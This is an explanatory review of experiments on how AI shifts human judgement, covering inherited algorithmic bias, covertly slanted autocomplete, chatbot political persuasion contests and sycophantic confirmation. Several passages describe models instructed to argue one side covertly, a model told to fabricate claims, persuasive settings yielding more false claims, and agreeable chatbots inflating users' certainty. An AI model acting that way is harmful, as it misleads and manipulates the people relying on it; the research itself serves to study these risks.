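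A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets with the algorithm as a partner. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. When the algorithm disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's also changed. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when judging alone beforehand, but with the algorithm this rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50.

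The researchers repeated this with human partners. They also swapped the labels, so that some participants thought the algorithm was a person and others thought human answers came from an AI. The table shows how far participants' first answers moved from their own baseline.

| Who gave the partner's answers | Who participants thought gave them | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
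| AI | A person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

The human partners had much less bias to pass on than the algorithm, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time against its 65%. The top and bottom rows therefore don't show that people learn bias from AI but not from each other. The second row suggests that a person who leaned towards sadness as heavily and as consistently as the algorithm might well have influenced others too.

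The swapped labels also help to separate learning from deference. Participants who thought human answers came from an AI switched in 32% of disagreements, while those who thought an algorithm's answers came from a person switched in only 17%. Yet the second group's first answers drifted at least as far, so they picked up their partner's bias despite deferring less.

This evidence has a gap, though, because the algorithm was present throughout. Participants could not copy an answer they had not seen, but they knew it was coming and may have tried to anticipate it. Vicente and Matute's experiments are a better test of whether bias lasts after the AI is gone, while Glickman and Sharot's are better at showing it build up.

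Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests how much of an AI's bias people absorb. They asked 120 people to estimate the percentage of moving dots that went from left to right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always right, one made random errors, and one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. After people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than at the start, or roughly 8% of the algorithm's bias. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for longer, and their estimates rose by about 5 points.

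The accurate algorithm had a similar but helpful effect, reducing the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought it had influenced them more than the biased algorithm had, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. This is stronger evidence that people don't notice the influence than answers to a general question about whether the AI made mistakes, because it compares what people believed about their own judgement with what had happened to it.

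### Pictures of financial managers

In their last experiment, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, without instructing it to be biased. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any ethnicity.

Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. After doing this 100 times, they saw the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and made the 100 choices again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

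This is closer to everyday life than judging dots, because people do scroll past generated pictures, but the result is harder to interpret. The researchers told participants that the pictures were of financial managers and came from an AI, so some may have treated them as evidence about the profession, and others may have guessed the experiment's purpose. Participants also made their second round of choices straight after seeing the pictures. An effect of 6 percentage points could easily be gone the next day, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody has yet tested how long it lasts.

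An AI can also push against a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments in which people chose traits to describe men and women, first alone and then with an AI's recommendations. Recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged them reversed the pattern. The effect was just as clear when GPT-3.5 wrote a short character description with each recommendation. These experiments measured choices while the AI was helping, so they show how easily its bias can redirect people but not whether the effect lasts.

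### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

Research on autocomplete tools suggests that people may absorb a tool's slant within a few minutes, whereas learning a rule takes dozens of examples. This research began with small matters, such as whether biased text suggestions make people's restaurant reviews more positive. Jakesch and colleagues extended it to public issues with their experiment about social media, in which slanted assistants moved opinions by about 0.2 SD.

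The study's 1,506 participants had to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. Participants with an assistant saw a suggestion in grey text about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and could accept it word by word. The assistant used GPT-3, with hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad, regardless of what the participant had written.

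The slant affected the writing more than the opinions. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of the effect on the writing, which was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers were affected too, and most people did more than accept the model's suggestions. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

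Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had thought about social media before the experiment. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make a change of mind very hard to notice.

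Several of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They had 2,582 people write short essays and then measured their attitudes.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. Others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments first, then wrote without help. This group's results show how far the arguments alone changed people's minds. The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, so something about getting the arguments while writing must have added to it.

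Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who wrote with the AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. In Velez and colleagues' study of basic income, one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved people about as far, although the topics and participants differed.

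The first experiment compared groups only after the writing task, so it couldn't show whether anyone's attitudes had changed. The second measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the task. It used GPT-4 and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned left on some topics and right on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" in an essay on the death penalty. The assistant continued by arguing that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment.

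People who had the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its position, while people who wrote unaided did not move. About three-quarters of those who had it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggested words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci concluded that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes.

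This result is striking, but the people who accepted nothing chose to write without help, so they may have differed from the rest from the start. One likely difference would make the result more impressive. In Jakesch and colleagues' earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened here, the people who accepted nothing would have included more opponents of testing than the comparison group, yet they ended up closer to the assistant's side. Other differences, such as confidence or writing experience, could have shifted the result in either direction.

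In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how suggestions could affect what people think even when they turn them down. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately played back a recording of each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

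People normally start writing by searching their memory for something to say. The interviews suggest that the assistant interrupted this search. When participants paused to think, a suggestion would appear, and they would start judging whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought about the subject. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

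People could agree with a suggestion even when it led them away from what they had meant to write. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". The assistant had determined which true points this person considered, without having to convince them of anything false. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes spent their next few sentences arguing against it, so it still affected what they wrote about.

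Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logs. They sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with family. If a participant saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. The assistants supplied about 31% of the text but shortened the task by only about 7.5%, partly because reading and judging suggestions takes time.

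The 1.65 figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever people had already written. Someone who had begun to write about loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. Compared with people who had no assistant, those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

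Most of the 19 participants felt in full control because they could always delete or rewrite a suggestion. But they could not choose which suggestions they saw, and the slant came from that selection. Three people found the assistant a constant nuisance, and one of them noticed how positive it was and decided not to use its ideas. Another typed as fast as possible so that the suggestions would not have time to appear.

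### What an answer a few minutes later can show

The tasks in these experiments make people unusually easy to teach and influence. Lindsay Syndrome is fictional, so participants had no prior knowledge of it, and half a second is too short to study 12 faces. People with so little information have good reason to take cues from a partner. A pathologist, by contrast, has years of training and sometimes learns from later tests that a diagnosis was wrong. Vicente and Matute deliberately kept expertise out because it would have made the cause of the errors harder to identify. Their evidence that bias inheritance can happen is therefore quite strong, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens among professionals.

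The biases were also strong and consistent. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about every problem sample, and 86% of the full sentences that Jakesch and colleagues' assistant suggested took the intended side. Real products are rarely biased so consistently. Bhat and colleagues say that their results may overstate the effect of more neutral models or of tools that interrupt less. However, participants used these assistants once, for a few minutes, whereas people use autocomplete every day, and other people read what they write with it. Even if the experiments exaggerate the effect of a single session, they could miss the effect of repeated use.

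The most serious problem is that these experiments don't show whether the effects last. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the trials without AI immediately followed the trials with it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes weeks before the essay, which let them show that attitudes changed, but they measured them again only minutes after it. Jakesch and colleagues described the shift in their participants as "likely transient".

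Whether the shift in opinion lasts may depend on why it occurs. Williams-Ceci lists three explanations that would fit the results. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer what they believe from their own essay. Or the assistant's arguments may still be fresh in their minds when the survey begins. In that last case, the shift would probably fade as soon as they thought about something else. An opinion that someone has come to regard as their own could last longer, especially if they defend it to other people.

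It is less likely that participants were just trying to please the researchers. Only about 14% of the people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed their attitude questions with questions on unrelated subjects. But people can sincerely report an opinion that they hold only temporarily. A second survey a month later would settle much of this, but neither autocomplete study included one.

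### Slant in models that nobody told to take sides

Researchers built or chose the bias in nearly all these experiments, with the image generator as an exception. Ordinary users encounter whatever slant a model already has. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, but that models differ and a single model can lean different ways on different issues.

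A model with a slight political lean can still produce text that is no more slanted than what people would have read otherwise. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them. The summaries were mostly less politically biased than the articles, particularly in international news, but on a few subjects they moved left. When the original article was neutral, 14% of summaries about gender and diversity leaned left and 3% leaned right, compared with 10% and 4% for abortion. Neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries 9% of the time and left-leaning ones 1% of the time, so some of the tilt came from the outlet rather than a fixed preference in the model.

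Summaries can also change the tone of a text without pushing readers in any one direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, which are now several generations old, changed the framing in about 15% of summaries. One small model did so in 34.5%. In summaries of news interviews, neutral passages became negative about as often as the reverse, though a reader of one such summary might still get the wrong impression.

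Slant can also reach people who never use the AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures the bias that models introduce when they improve or draft social media posts, which other users then read as the poster's opinions.

Much less research has examined how an AI's default slant affects readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in a setting close to everyday use. Its 2,004 participants looked at imitation search results on four debated topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved participants' attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards the position they presented, and attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. Because the researchers chose which side each summary took, the experiment doesn't show whether real search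 summaries are slanted enough to influence readers.

The most direct test of this view is in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,912 people read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments (press release, *AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026). Some summaries came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o. The researchers asked GPT-4o for some summaries with a liberal or conservative slant and for others without specifying a slant.

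Karell told AlphaGalileo, a research news service, that asking a chatbot for historical facts can influence opinions even when the facts are accurate and nobody has told it to persuade. This answers the objection that only deliberately biased models have such effects. But someone who learns true things about a strike and thinks better of the strikers may be better informed, not mistaken. To call the change a bias, researchers would have to show that the summary left out or played down something a fair account would include. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for that because its editors also choose what to emphasise.

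Karell described the effects as "modest" but said they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is a reasonable worry, but the effects could also fade between uses or be offset by other sources. Bias did grow with exposure in the experiments on faces and dots, though these ran for a few hundred trials and gave participants no other source of information. Among people using a chatbot for ordinary purposes, Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert arguments against basic income moved attitudes by only 0.034 SD.

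## The view that AI persuades people through conversation

Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice that the AI favoured one side. Chatbots that argue openly for a side also change people's minds, and some political scientists and psychologists think AI influences opinion most strongly through conversation. They explain this mainly by a chatbot's ability to supply many relevant claims very quickly. On this information account, the chatbot's manner and any information it has about the person matter much less.

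### How a persuasion experiment works

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then had a text conversation with an LLM instructed to persuade them of one position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

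The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points means that people who talked to the chatbot ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its position than the control group. It does not mean that 10% of them changed sides. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

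Talking to a chatbot persuaded people more than reading a message did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.9 points larger. The short message was therefore about two-thirds as persuasive as the conversation. The results for GPT-4.5, a larger model, were similar. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

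### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models on 707 political positions. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
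| Picking the reply most likely to persuade (freely available models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to provide information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Further training after the initial stage affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in this further training, yet the gap between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

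Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In the preprint, they report that this raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so people who want a persuasive chatbot don't need access to the largest models. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

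The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two psychological techniques: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Personalisation added less than a point however the researchers did it, even when the model had the person's age, gender, politics and reasons for their initial view. This is some reassurance for those who fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data.

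The changes that made chatbots more persuasive mostly also led them to make more checkable claims. When instructed to provide information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Other factors may also matter, especially among the freely available models.

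### More claims, and more of them wrong

An LLM with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims and agreed closely with the LLM. But the most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

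The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

David Rand, a senior author of the paper, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts makes false claims because "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". If so, the false claims would result from the number of claims and would not themselves make the chatbot more persuasive.

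Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make information up. It was no more persuasive than the same model with ordinary instructions to provide information, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, because the training on persuasive conversations made models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

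### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot had instructions to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

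*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Science News gives almost 4 points for Harris voters and 2.3 for Trump voters, so accounts differ on which side moved further. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

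The effects were much larger outside the US presidential race. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason is that Americans already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump, so a few more facts made little difference. The experiments did not test this directly, and the countries differed in many other ways.

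Lin and colleagues also found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 strategies, and that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects an imbalance in the models' knowledge. About a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained a month later.

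### A contest with champion debaters

Advertisements cannot answer objections, so an AI that is more persuasive than an advertisement may not be more persuasive than a skilled person in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments. Across 18,978 conversations, an AI or human partner tried to persuade 6,923 people, and the researchers did not tell these people whether their partner was human.

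In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models with instructions to provide information, and they competed against four groups of people:

- 132 ordinary online workers;
- the 87 best performers from a tournament that started with 1,154 workers;
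- 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions;
- 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten policies and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's advantage over them |
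|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Even the most persuasive human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

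This is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers. It is weaker evidence about a doctor writing to a patient or a friend trying to change a friend's mind, because years of trust could make up for having fewer facts at hand. Speaking aloud would also reduce the AI's advantage in typing speed, though it might not remove it.

### Holding AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from both sides. First, they coached 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Before coaching, its lead had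 been 6.0 points against the AI in the same experiment. (The smaller figure of 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

Second, they slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers made the AI wait about as long as the debaters did and adjusted its instructions each day until its messages averaged 55 words. This slower, briefer AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

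With short messages, the AI's whole advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This tie supports the information account because the models and their basic strategy stayed the same. If the advantage had come from better arguments or more skilful wording, some of it should have remained. The slower AI also had about as many turns as the fast one, so the fast AI did not win by keeping people talking for longer.

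Two other results support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were.

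A smaller study of lifestyle choices such as going vegan found a similar imbalance, with GPT-4 writing eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 differed in other ways too. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that it offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands, and that people found it more pleasant to talk to.

The tie has another possible explanation. The researchers changed speed and length together, so people talking to the slower AI had less to read and more time to think of objections. If the fast AI persuaded people partly by giving them no time to object, slowing it down would have removed that advantage too. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give people the same claims at different speeds.

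### Donations and the months afterwards

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues studied donations of real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what donations achieve.

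Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. However, the canvassers were working by text, and people were donating from a small sum they had only just received. It is hard to infer from this how well either would persuade people to donate monthly from their salaries.

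In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment got another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

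### Arguing back

People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), Tomaino and S. Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion with an LLM, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The LLM always argued against the participant's view, but they told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person.

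Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this matters because people who argue remind themselves why they hold their view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed. Participants may therefore have seen little point in arguing with it.

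The experiments tested this explanation well. When the researchers said that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI label lost some of its advantage. The label also lost its advantage when Tomaino and his colleague used a one-way message.

An earlier debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues gave tentative evidence of the same thing. People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, according to Reason, a magazine. The researchers wondered whether losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants were guessing whether their opponent was an AI, and those already inclined to agree may have been more likely to guess "AI". Tomaino's random labels avoid this problem.

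Tomaino's finding could also explain part of the tie with the coached debaters. People rated the slower AI as more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. If they therefore argued back more, the AI would have become less persuasive even if it made just as many claims. However, a preference for machines can't fully explain AI persuasion. In research on conspiracy beliefs, Rand and colleagues found that a chatbot's arguments still worked when people thought they came from a human expert.

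### When instructions to give facts backfire

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the information account. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested seven models from 2025 on two issues in the United States: a higher minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants.

Conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video in favour of them. (Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments instead measured changes in points on a scale.) But the video lasted at most a minute and the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the chatbots also held people's attention for longer.

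Chen and colleagues gave some chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and others the information-based instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues found most effective in 2025. The table shows how far each model moved support, in percentage points, in the second experiment.

| Model | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
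| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model on average across both kinds of instructions, and Grok was the least. The information instructions made those two more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. An older model, GPT-4.1, was also less persuasive with these instructions in the first experiment, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of named sources, evidence and numbers had no clear relationship with changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship, possibly because chatbots suggested actions more often to people who were already changing their minds. Participants were persuaded less in conversations where the chatbot directly rebutted them. This fits Tomaino's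 idea that arguing strengthens people's existing views, but stubborn participants may also have provoked more rebuttals.

Chen and colleagues also question whether Lin and colleagues' results show that facts are essential. Barring a model from using facts could make it less persuasive by making its conversation worse in other ways.

These results show that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the amount of information matters, because they rely on a rating for sources and numbers rather than a count of claims, and the researchers did not limit how much the chatbots could write. The contest with the debaters did have such a limit. The information account therefore explains AI's advantage over people better than it explains why one AI is more persuasive than another.

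### Reasons, or too many claims to check

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. It is unclear how well people can inspect what a fast chatbot writes. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote nearly 2,000 words in a typical conversation and made a new checkable claim roughly every 23 seconds.

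There is a reasonable case that people were responding to evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 paper links its results to research on "quasi-Bayesian" persuasion, in which people adjust their opinions as they get new information and adjust them more when they know less. In the contest, AI's advantage over humans was indeed larger among people who knew less about the issue. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to change their opinions after talking to LLMs. We would expect the opposite if chatbots mainly worked on people who don't want to think. (The same paper found that people who trusted LLMs more were also easier to move.)

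But people in the contest could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to people changing their opinions. Someone who hears 20 claims and believes them all, when six are false, may have reasoned carefully and still be misinformed.

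A chatbot instructed to support a higher minimum wage will leave out the best evidence against it, even if everything it says is true, and a careful listener should allow for that. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle points out that the democratic ideal of following the better argument depends on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions. A one-sided chatbot doesn't provide that, and neither does an advertisement or a canvasser.

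Questioning the chatbot may not help much. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who challenged an LLM's answer to a business problem. The harder they pushed to check the answer, the more the LLM argued for its original conclusion. MIT Sloan recommends checking a chatbot's output outside the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two involve thinking about the claims, but under the third, someone could be persuaded without taking in any of them.

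Opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner, so how long an effect lasts is some evidence of how carefully people thought. After five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. This doesn't suggest that people thought less carefully about the AI's claims, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is inconclusive.

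## The view that agreeable AI hardens what people already think

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots argued for positions that researchers had chosen. Some psychologists and computer scientists worry more about chatbots that agree with whatever the user already thinks. In their view, a chatbot can distort someone's judgement just by repeating their own opinion as if it were independent support. If someone asks two friends and a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot would have taken their side whatever they told it, they have only two outside opinions, even though they seem to have three.

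If this view is right, a sycophantic chatbot should make its users more certain and push those who disagree with each other further apart. A chatbot with its own slant, by contrast, pushes all its users in the same direction.

### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that the landlord is overcharging for heating. The tenant mentions this suspicion to a chatbot three times, and each time the chatbot offers a fact that supports it. The tenant assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to reply this way if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each reply then doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and finally 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

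But if the chatbot supports any suspicion a user mentions, its replies are equally likely whether the suspicion is true or false. Each reply multiplies the odds by 1, so the tenant should still be at 50%. The tenant did the arithmetic correctly, and the facts may all have been true, but the tenant wrongly assumed that the chatbot could have disagreed.

Batista and Griffiths give a general version of this argument. In their model, a person sees initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. If the chatbot is impartial, it replies with examples from the world as it is, and the person gradually gets closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. They prove that such a reply leaves beliefs unchanged when averaged over many people.

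Individuals still become more certain, however. If the initial evidence led 60% of tenants to suspect overcharging and 40% to suspect a faulty meter, long conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would leave about 60% almost certain of overcharging and about 40% almost certain of a faulty meter. They would all feel they had learned something, but the group would be no closer to the truth.

The 2-4-6 experiment tested this prediction. Its 557 participants had three rounds with a GPT-5.1 chatbot. In each round, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

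| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, chosen without regard to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
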